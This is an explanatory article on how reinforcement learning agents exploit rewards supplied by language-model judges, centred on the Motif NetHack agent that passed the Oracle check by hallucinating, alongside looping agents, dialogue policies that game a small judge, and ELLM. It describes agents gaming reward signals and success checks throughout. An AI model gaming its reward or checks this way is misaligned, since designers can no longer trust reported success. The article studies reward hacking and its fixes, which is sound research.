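# How reinforcement learning agents exploit rewards that come from language models

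## How a language model rewards an agent, and what counts as exploiting it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated kitchen or a conversation. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. For a chat model, the observation is the user's prompt, the action is the answer, and the model usually gets a single reward once the answer is complete.

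In many games, a few lines of code can compute the reward. Rewards for other tasks are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a formula over the robot's sensors often captures the wanted behavior only roughly. Researchers have increasingly used language models to supply the reward. A language model in this role, called a judge, reads a description, a picture or an answer and returns a verdict. Agents trained on a judge's verdicts sometimes learn to get good verdicts without doing the task.

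Agents exploit rewards because the training procedure has no access to the task except through the reward. It samples some behavior, looks up the reward, and makes whatever earned more than usual more probable. The update is the same whether or not the reward came for the reason the designers intended, and the agent needs no insight or intent. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares one common training algorithm to natural selection, since kinds of answer with above-average reward spread through the policy's output and the others die out. In its analysis, a kind of answer that the policy never produces cannot spread, however high its reward would be. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) applies the same idea to faulty judges: training reinforces the exploitation of a flaw only if the policy happens to produce an answer that triggers the flaw and the judge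 then accepts that answer.

### PPO and GRPO

Two training algorithms recur in the documented cases, and both use the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually estimates the expected result with a second network trained alongside the policy. It limits each update by "clipping", which removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than about 20% in the favored direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39.

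Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a judge accepts four answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. Accepted answers get a larger advantage when fewer are accepted. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the judge on that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. The model changes in this way even when the marks are wrong. Designers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting policy, to help prevent the model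 from over-optimizing a flawed reward, but Lyu and colleagues trained without one.

### Three ways for a language model to supply the reward

The most direct way to get a reward from a language model is to show it an agent's attempt and ask whether the attempt was good. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a description of the task, the user's goal (as examples or as a phrase), a text account of what the agent had done, and a question asking whether the outcome met the goal. A small hand-written program turned GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0. Another hand-written program produced the text account, so GPT-3 had no direct access to the game. In one test, the agent had to accept or refuse proposed splits of a sum of money according to a user's sense of fairness. A single worked example was enough for GPT-3 if it came with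 an explanation. Without the explanation, the accuracy of the rewards fell by 31.67% on average and the accuracy of the trained agents by 28.8%, so the agents learned most of GPT-3's error.

Direct scoring now often uses a rubric, a weighted list of written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 earns 0.6. For robots, the judge may be a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text.

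When a correct answer is available, the judge can compare the policy's answer with it. Simple rules can also do this, but they can fail when a correct answer is written differently. For example, a program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. A language model handles unfamiliar wording better but accepts more wrong answers. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one study in the review found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

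The remaining way is to ask which of two things is better and train a small reward model on the answers. Christiano and colleagues did this with people, who watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with a language model. The agent played NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game that occasionally displays a short message about what just happened. The language model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, was given two of these messages as captions and chose one or neither.

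Both groups turned choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives items A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose a caption about a door opening scores 2 and one about bumping into a wall scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, that the judge prefers the door caption. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the judge preferred the door caption and 1.31 if it preferred the wall caption. If the judge replies "neither", training moves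 the two scores closer together.

Distilling the judge in this way means that computing the reward takes less compute, since a small network can score every step of a long game. But the network's scoring stays fixed unless it is retrained, and Klissarov and colleagues did not retrain theirs on the new behavior their agent produced. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

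### What reward hacking is

All three arrangements produce a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π, the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

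V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where the owner values each clean room at 1 but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy favors the worse policy. If the proxy also rewarded a clean bedroom, no such pair of policies would exist.

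That second proxy is safe only because the robot has a short list of fixed policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may also act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Practically every language-model judge is hackable by this definition, so it is of limited use for diagnosis. They call the definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

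A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true goal is short commutes, and the optimized policy does worse than ordinary human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022.

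Neither definition is easy to apply to tasks like medical advice, because nobody can write down the true reward. Experimenters usually substitute a reference judge, which is a stronger model or panel that plays no part in the reward, and look for behavior that raises the proxy reward without serving the goal. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models as reference judges, and treated them as a better measure than the training judge but not as the truth. They point out that exploitation and real improvement can grow together in the same policy. Such a policy could still be better than the one it started from, in which case the 2024 definition would not count it as hacking.

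### Incompetence and noise

In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. This differs from ordinary failure. A robot that never reaches the object it should grasp scores badly on both, and more training may help it. When an agent does hack its reward, the two often rise together at first. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward then collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept climbing, so early progress is weak evidence that a judge is sound.

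Noise is harder to distinguish from exploitation, because a noisy judge also rewards bad work. Rad and colleagues analyzed GRPO with a judge that randomly makes both false positives (accepting wrong answers) and false negatives (rejecting correct ones). They found that the direction of learning depends on the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.7. If the difference is above zero, the policy still improves toward the same end point as it would without these errors, but more slowly. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse.

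Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards, it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, whereas the theory predicts only slower learning.

Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with a checker rigged to accept any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unrigged checker. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. A judge's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred at random, the policy has nothing to learn from the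 error. But if the judge accepts that answer because of a particular phrase, the policy can learn to write the phrase every time, and the false-positive rate on its output then rises toward 100%.

### Where the fault can lie

When an agent exploits its reward, the flaw may be in the judge or in another part of the system that produces the reward. Suppose a robot arm is told to close a drawer. After each attempt, a camera photographs the scene, a captioning program describes the photograph in a sentence, and a language model acts as the judge, using the sentence to decide whether the drawer is closed. A separate hand-written check adds a bonus when the gripper comes within a centimeter of the cabinet.

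**The caption or image omits what matters.** The arm leaves the drawer half open and stops in front of the gap. The caption is "The arm rests against the drawer; no gap is visible," and the judge answers yes when asked whether the drawer is closed. That answer is reasonable given the caption, and a more capable judge might well agree, so the fix has to improve the evidence, for instance with a second camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports a very similar case with human evaluators, in which a robot put its manipulator between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

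**The judge misinterprets sufficient evidence.** Suppose the caption is now "The arm pushes the drawer, which stops a hand's width short of the cabinet," and the judge still answers yes, perhaps because pushing sounds like closing. The caption contains enough information for the correct answer, but the judge misinterprets it. Researchers can test for this error by giving a reference judge exactly the same input, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. They distinguished such errors from omissions in the rubric. If a rubric never mentions accuracy or brevity, a judge can mark every listed criterion correctly and still reward a poor answer. A stronger judge doesn't solve this problem, because it applies the same incomplete rubric.

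**The hand-written check is wrong.** The arm reaches past the open drawer and touches the cabinet. The caption is accurate and the judge correctly outputs "no", but the check gives the bonus anyway because it measures the gripper's position, not the drawer's. Replacing the language model would not fix this. The mistake is easy to blame on the judge because designers often add the two rewards together. Klissarov and colleagues trained their agent on a weighted sum of the game's own reward and an intrinsic reward (one that designers add to encourage useful behavior) derived from the judge's preferences. The agent's best-known exploit, hallucinating the character it had to find, satisfied the game's hand-written success check.

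Comparing an output with a reference answer can have the same three faults, and the reference answer may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, were incorrect. They also list cases in which the policy can alter the checking program or its surroundings. Skalse and colleagues classify such tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

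## The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player whose character dies has to start again from the top. Researchers train agents on it through the NetHack Learning Environment, a program that gives the agent the screen's contents as arrays of numbers and passes the agent's key presses to the game. Agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing if they were rewarded only for winning. The program therefore includes seven easier tasks, which its makers describe as "only proxy tasks" in Meta AI's *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning*.

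One of these is the Oracle task. The Oracle is a character who appears in every game, on a random dungeon level from the fifth to the ninth. The agent gets a reward for reaching the Oracle and nothing for progress on the way. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), the paper that introduced the program, set the reward at 1,000, while Klissarov and colleagues give it as 50. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 0.001 for each action that doesn't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall or navigating a menu. The first agents tested on the task succeeded in at most 0.02% of games and rarely left the first level.

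### Motif's three phases

Motif addresses this problem by adding an intrinsic reward for ordinary good play. In the first phase, Llama 2 compares pairs of game messages. To collect the messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten copies of a standard agent on the game's score for a billion steps each, and saved 100 games from each copy every 100 million steps. They made 500,000 pairs from the resulting set of about 10 million observations.

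Before each choice, Llama 2 had to describe its knowledge of NetHack and analyze both messages. The prompt also included an instruction to prefer agents that maximize the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs", but did not mention the Oracle. Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 90% of the time.

In the second phase, the researchers trained the reward model on Llama 2's choices for 80% of the pairs and used the rest to check the reward model's predictions. They then rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, set those below the median to zero, and reduced the reward for messages that recur within a game.

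In the third phase, PPO trains a new agent on a weighted sum of the two rewards. For the Oracle task, this was

total reward = 0.1 × intrinsic reward + 10 × task reward

Reaching the Oracle is therefore worth 10 × 50 = 500. A message that scores one standard deviation above the mean adds 0.1 the first time it appears, so one success is worth 5,000 such messages. For the task of maximizing the game's score, the researchers weighted both rewards at 0.1. They tested other weights on that task and found that similar weights worked best, but they report no such test for the Oracle task.

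### What the agent learned

The original paper reports that the combined reward led to success in about 30% of games, averaged over ten training runs. Until then, no method had made meaningful progress on the task without learning from human players. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle, as Klissarov and colleagues also note in their summary of the work, and the intrinsic reward alone did not lead to success either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, gives the success rate as 40% instead.

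When the researchers looked at how the agent was succeeding, they found that it almost never went past the first level, although the Oracle is at least four levels further down. It had learned the following sequence:

1. The agent stays alive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures.
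3. It finds another monster and stays next to it without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing. If it comes to look like the Oracle before the hallucination ends, the environment declares the task complete and pays the reward.

The task reward alone could not teach this sequence, because PPO had nothing to reinforce until the agent first succeeded. The intrinsic reward changed what the agent did before that first success. On the score task, agents trained only on the intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than agents trained on the score. The reward model also gave high scores to messages about whether to eat a corpse. An agent that survives, fights and eats corpses will occasionally eat a yellow mold, and sometimes be near another monster while it hallucinates. Once one of these accidents led to success,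 the reward of 500 strongly reinforced the actions before it.

The third step goes against the intrinsic reward, since messages about killing monsters also scored highly. The agent normally attacks monsters that come near it, and it had to learn not to while hallucinating. The task reward was large enough to make up for the lost kills. The intrinsic reward thus trained the agent to survive long enough to find a mold, and the task reward trained it to wait beside a monster afterwards.

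The agent found the trick through trial and error. Llama 2 had finished comparing messages before the agent played its first game, so it did not suggest any of this.

### What the environment checked

The environment's hand-written success check, not Llama 2, determined whether the agent had found the Oracle. The check marks the task complete when the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent's on the displayed map. But NetHack draws the map as the character perceives it, so a hallucinating character's map shows the wrong monsters, and this caused the check to report a false success. The check that used the position of a robot's gripper to determine whether a drawer was closed had the same kind of fault.

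On the screen, the Oracle is an "@", but so are the player's own character and about 80 kinds of monster. If the check accepted any "@", the agent could succeed by standing next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level. One of the paper's two lead authors later looked at how the task works and confirmed that the check accepts only the Oracle's specific symbol. The environment can make this distinction because it also represents the map as numbers, with almost 6,000 possible values for the different monsters, objects and kinds of floor. Even so, the check relies on how things appear on the map.

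The lead authors have also called the behavior wireheading, which means getting reward by interfering with the sensors that measure success instead of by succeeding. The term fits if the displayed map counts as the sensor. However, the agent used only moves that the game allows and did not alter the program that computes the reward. An agent that rewrote that program would also be wireheading, but preventing this would require different safeguards, such as denying the agent access to the code.

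Klissarov and colleagues had changed how eating works in the environment, but the exploit probably does not depend on this change. In the standard version, agents can't eat most of the food they carry, so the researchers added a key that lets the agent eat a random item from its inventory. A dead monster's corpse lies on the floor, however, and the standard environment already lets agents answer yes to the game's prompt to eat food there. It also includes an eating task, for which its makers recommend corpses as a steady source of food. The new key could still have helped indirectly by making it easier to avoid starvation during the long wait for a mold, but the paper reports no run without the change.

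### The odds of hallucinating the Oracle

A NetHack player objected that the trick should rarely work, since the game has about 385 kinds of monster and a hallucinated one could look like any of them. If each is equally likely and the appearance changes once per turn, the probability of seeing the Oracle at least once in n turns is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − 1/385)^n

The probability reaches 30% after about 137 turns and would reach about 41% over the full hallucination, which lasts around 200 turns. But a beginner's character is unlikely to survive 137 turns next to a hostile monster without fighting back. Staying next to the character's pet would be safer, but pets move away and are faster than the player.

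The lead author who had examined the check replied that the agent had a way around this. Pressing Enter changes the appearance of hallucinated monsters without advancing the game's clock, so the agent can stand next to a monster and press the key until it looks like the Oracle, without giving it a chance to attack. The paper describes an agent that has to survive the encounter and does not mention the key.

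With this method, the number of appearances no longer depends on how many turns the agent can survive. The agent needs 385 appearances on average, and 886 give it a 90% chance of success. The environment penalizes actions that take no game time, but the penalty for 385 key presses totals only 0.385. That is less than 1% of the reward of 50, far too little to discourage the trick.

The player's calculation gives a 30% chance of success for a character who is already hallucinating next to a monster, whereas the agent's 30% success rate covers whole games, including those in which it died early or never met a yellow mold. If the agent can see new appearances with almost no effort, most failures probably happen in the earlier steps. Success could also vary widely between training runs, with the agent learning the trick in some and not in others.

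### Repairing the check

Klissarov and colleagues tried the most direct fix, a variant of the task called "oracle-sober" in which success counts only if the agent is next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. The agent trained on the combined reward still made progress, but succeeded less often than on the original task. An agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone did slightly better than the comparison methods, even though it got no reward for reaching the Oracle.

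In this experiment, the researchers kept Motif's reward and changed only the condition for success, so the trick no longer worked. Some of the agents then reached the real Oracle. This is strong evidence that the fault was in the original success condition, and that the task was not beyond Motif. The original agent had learned an easier way to get the same reward.

The paper calls this variant "un-hackable", but the new condition rules out only the trick that the researchers had already found. A more general fix would be to check which monster is next to the agent in the game's internal records, instead of on the displayed map. The environment also reports the current dungeon level at every step, so requiring the agent to be on the fifth level or deeper would have rejected every success on the first level. The agent could still have learned to hallucinate the Oracle further down, but it would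 have had to make most of the intended journey.

The agent's average depth could have revealed the exploit without anyone watching the games. It would have shown that the agent was apparently finding the Oracle on levels where the Oracle never appears. The success rate of 30% alone looked like a breakthrough on a very hard task.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the judge

The trick also disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt and left the faulty check in place. The new prompt asked Llama 2 to summarize the "obvious effect" of each message, comment on its uncertainty, and choose the message more likely to show improvement. The original had asked which was more likely to show progress, and had used the word "descriptions" instead of "messages". Llama 2 compared the same 500,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model on its answers. An agent trained with this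 reward learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two prompts, which ask for nearly the same thing. The usual test would not have revealed it either, because agents trained with either prompt did about equally well on the score task. Many kinds of behavior earn a good score in NetHack, so small changes in the reward have little effect on the score. In the Oracle task, very few behaviors earn anything, and a small change in the reward can determine which one the agent finds first.

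Rewording the prompt is therefore not a reliable fix. The hallucination would still have satisfied the check, and longer training or a different random start might have led the agent back to it. The paper tests only one alternative prompt, so it is also unclear which changes mattered.

A larger judge did not remove the problem either. Agents trained on the choices of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 passed the original check for finding the Oracle much more consistently than those trained with the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions. But the check also counts hallucinated Oracles, and the agents with the 70-billion-parameter judge mostly passed it by hallucinating, so at least some of the improvement came from more exploitation.

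Later results suggest that the judge's size was not what mattered. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the newer Llama 3.1 as judges. They found no significant difference between the two on the Oracle task. The smaller model was apparently good enough at comparing the simple messages that appear early in the game.

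They also tested a reward that needed no language model to judge the messages. It was based on how similar the words in each message were to those in a sentence describing good play, and it was lower for repeated messages. Agents trained with it did about as well as Motif's on the main tasks. But word similarity could not distinguish opposite instructions, so a request to collect gold without fighting and a request to fight without collecting gold produced nearly identical agents.

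The extra reward still has to favor useful events over useless ones, but a rough measure may be enough. When Klissarov and colleagues gave the same reward for every message, the agent made no meaningful progress towards the Oracle. The comparison is imperfect because Zheng and colleagues used a version of the environment with built-in shortcuts for eating and some other actions. They mention that agents can exploit the Oracle task but do not report how their own agents succeeded, so their success rates on it may include hallucinated Oracles.

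### Does "misalignment by composition" fit?

Klissarov and colleagues call the underlying phenomenon misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behavior that emerges when an agent optimizes several rewards together, though optimizing each one alone leads to aligned behavior. They suggest it could also affect chat models, whose training often combines several rewards.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can choose between two good policies, A and B, and a bad one, C.

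| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B (good) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C (bad) | 9 | 9 | 18 |

An agent trained on the first reward alone would learn A, and one trained on the second alone would learn B. An agent trained on the sum would learn C, the bad policy. This can happen because each reward already wrongly ranks C above one of the good policies. If both rewards ranked every pair of policies correctly, their sum would too.

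The NetHack case only partly matches this pattern, because the intrinsic reward alone seemed to produce reasonable behavior. For example, agents trained on it killed their own pets in about 33% of games, though with large variation, compared with 99% for agents trained on the game's score. Killing a pet earns points, but most human players would avoid it.

The task reward is the weaker part of the argument. An agent trained on it alone avoided behaving badly only because it learned nothing useful, so its behavior is little evidence of what a more capable agent would do with the same reward. Agents that had to reach the real Oracle succeeded less often than agents that could hallucinate it, so at this level of skill the task reward by itself favored hallucination over the intended behavior. An expert who could reach the Oracle in every game would have less reason to hallucinate it.

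The term therefore correctly describes when the behavior appeared, but it can mislead about the cause. The task reward was already flawed before it was combined with Motif's intrinsic reward, which made the agent far more likely to trigger the flaw. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers had a similar explanation. They suspected that Motif's better exploration had exposed the agent to parts of the game that earlier agents rarely reached. The reworded prompt changed which behaviors the agent tried without fixing the flaw, which is consistent with this explanation.

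Extra skill doesn't always lead an agent to exploit a flaw. Dharna and colleagues also describe OpenAI agents that learned to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, by imitating human players. The researchers then trained them with rewards for obtaining certain items. A glitch let an agent make a useless item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the hand-written reward still counted the item. An agent that had imitated a broad range of human play learned to use the glitch and failed to progress to better tools. Another agent, which had imitated only the first few minutes of games, when players make their basic tools, learned to craft the items properly. The researchers thought this agent was better at the basic steps, so it went on to earn larger rewards that the useless items could not provide.

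## Game agents that chase the messages a language model prefers

The Oracle exploit relied on a faulty success check, but Motif's intrinsic reward is also weak because it scores only a line of text. NetHack prints a message on only 10% to 20% of screens, and Klissarov and colleagues gave their reward model just the message, without the map, the character's health or the dungeon level. Two situations that produce the same message therefore earn the same reward, even if only one of them is useful progress. An agent can gain by finding the easiest way to trigger a high-reward message.

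### The highest- and lowest-ranked messages

To see what the reward encouraged, Klissarov and colleagues ranked a set of messages by their scores. Many of those near the top describe real progress, such as opening a door, finding a hidden passage, going down the stairs or killing a newt. An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The researchers attribute this to the agent being rewarded for steps that tend to come before success. Opening a door achieves little by itself, but it usually leads to a discovery, and an agent rewarded for opening it doesn't have to work out later which of its actions led there.

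Other messages near the top are harder to justify. "It's a wall" appears when the character walks into one. "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol" describes a background noise that the game produces at random. Another message reports that a monster has bitten the character. The paper doesn't give the scores, so these messages may have earned the agent much less reward than opening a door.

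The reward model's lowest-ranked messages include errors about unknown commands, reports of kicking the character's own kitten, and "Everything looks SO boring now", which NetHack prints when a hallucination ends. Motif replaces every score below the median with zero, so the agent isn't penalized for triggering these messages. Klissarov and colleagues accepted this loss of information to reduce noise.

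Some of the errors probably came from Llama 2. The paper prints Llama 2's explanation for preferring a message that mentioned a staircase up and a helmet to one that mentioned only solid stone. According to that explanation, the staircase offered a way deeper into the dungeon. But a staircase up leads toward the surface, and on the first level it leads out of the dungeon. The message included the staircase's direction, so Llama 2 misread it. The paper presents the same explanation as an example of good common sense, and the preference may still have been reasonable because of the helmet.

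Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias toward longer messages, and warned that it could make the reward worse. They don't report an agent that exploited it. A NetHack agent has little room to do so because it can't write messages, only trigger ones the game prints. At most, the bias would favor events that the game describes at length.

A policy that writes its own text has much more freedom. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations and used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the judge. The policies learned to write implausibly long replies, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but this led to other exploits. All the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use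 in training.

### Messages that appear before anything has happened

Some messages appear when an action has only begun. Klissarov and colleagues found several of these when they changed the prompt to produce agents with different styles of play. In separate prompts, they asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that collect gold, agents that go down the dungeon, and agents that fight. For each prompt, they listed the messages that rose most in the ranking compared with a prompt that gave no hints about good play.

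"In what direction?" comes first in the lists for both gold and descending. The game prints this question after the player presses the key for an action such as opening or kicking a door, before anything happens to the door. The researchers read its high rank as another case of anticipation, since there may be gold or a new room behind the door. However, the agent earns the reward as soon as the question appears, so it could press the key, collect the reward and cancel the action. "The door resists!", which reports a failed attempt to open a door, also rose in both lists.

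The prompt about fighting, which called for agents that "engage in combat, for instance by killing monsters", had a more unpleasant effect. One of the messages that rose most in preference was "Really attack the little dog?", which the game displays when a player is about to attack their own pet. With the default prompt, messages about attacking the pet had been among the least preferred. As the researchers point out, the prompt called for combat regardless of the target, so the problem was an omission in the instructions and not a misreading by Llama 2. A more capable judge might have guessed that pets were an exception, but nothing in the prompt suggested it.

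These lists show only what the reward favored. The paper doesn't report how often the fighting agent killed its pet, or whether any agent pressed keys just to see the direction question. The prompts worked by the measures it does report. The gold agent collected 106% more gold than an agent trained with the prompt without hints, the fighting agent killed 150% more monsters, and the descending agent went down 17% more often. Agents that spent most of their time starting and canceling actions would probably not have done so well.

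Rewarding an agent for events that improve its prospects would be safer if it also lost reward when those prospects worsened. Suppose opening a door earns a reward of 1. If closing it earned −1, the two would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to keep repeating them. Motif's median cutoff removes the penalties, so the agent can still gain reward by repeating a cycle of good and bad events. The design needs another way to discourage repetition.

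### How the count limits repetition

Motif discourages repetition by dividing the reward for a message by a power of the number of times it has appeared. If r(m) is the reward model's score for message m, and N(m) is the number of times m has appeared so far in the current game, the intrinsic reward is

R(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Klissarov and colleagues set the threshold ε to the median score and β to 3. A message with a score of 2 therefore earns 2 the first time, 2/8 = 0.25 the second and 2/27 ≈ 0.07 the third.

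The total from repeating one message n times is its first reward multiplied by

1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + … + 1/n^β

The table shows this multiplier for several values of β, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

| β | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

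With β = 3, an agent that repeats a message forever earns a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. With β = 0, the count has no effect, so every repetition earns the full reward. In the Oracle task, 5,000 repetitions of a message that scored one standard deviation above the mean would then have been worth as much as finding the Oracle.

The formula limits repetition but doesn't correct a bad score. If walking into a wall earns a reward, the agent can still collect it once in every game. The formula also treats messages as repeats only if their wording is identical. An agent that kills ten newts earns about 1.2 times the reward for the first kill, while one that kills ten different kinds of monster earns ten times as much as for one kill. This usefully encourages variety. But "2 gold pieces" and "4 gold pieces" also count as different messages, and if a game printed a running total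 in every message, the formula wouldn't limit repetition at all. In a later experiment on NetHack, Zheng and colleagues recorded about 70,000 different messages during training, each of which would start with a count of zero in every new game.

### What happened without the count

Klissarov and colleagues tested different values of β and of the threshold on the task of maximizing the game's score. Most made little difference, but when they set β to 0, the agent got stuck in endless loops.

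According to the researchers, Llama 2's preferences encouraged the agent to seek out armor, weapons and other objects. Human players do the same, because equipment makes the character stronger. In this version of the task, however, the agent had no actions for using such objects, so the researchers say it kept pursuing goals it could not achieve. Llama 2 could not take this into account because its prompt described the game but not the agent's actions.

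The loops are the clearest documented case of an agent going wrong because of Motif's own reward. The explanation is less certain, because the paper doesn't describe which messages the agent repeated. It is also incomplete. The missing actions explain why the agent couldn't use a weapon it found, but an agent that could wield the weapon might still have preferred to trigger the message again. "You see here a runed dagger" was one of the highest-ranked messages, and NetHack prints such a message whenever the character steps onto the object's square. If the agent was walking back and forth over an object, it was getting the reward on every visit.

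Two other experiments suggest that the problem comes from rewarding repetition, regardless of which judge supplies the scores. Zheng and colleagues' word-similarity reward roughly matched Motif, but when they removed the count from it, the success rate fell to zero on all three tasks they tested. The other experiment used a system that rewards an agent for reaching suggested goals.

### Rewarding captions that resemble a goal

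This system, called ELLM, comes from Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. A language model reads a description of what the agent can see and suggests things to do, such as "chop tree" or "drink water". After each action, a captioning program describes what the agent has just done. A second, smaller model turns the caption and each suggested goal into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the system compares them by

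similarity = (caption vector · goal vector) / (length of caption vector × length of goal vector)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity to the closest goal exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that value as its reward; otherwise it receives nothing. In effect, the language model sets the goals, and a text-matching program checks whether the agent has reached them.

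ELLM normally rewards each goal only once per game, a stricter version of Motif's count. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent repeated a small set of easy goals and did not explore further.

ELLM was tested in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with the controls changed so that the agent could attempt nonsensical actions such as drinking a furnace. The agent learned to unlock about six achievements per game. An agent with exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked nine, and agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three.

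The researchers also compared the goals that the language model suggested with those for which the agent got a reward.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense, such as mining grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

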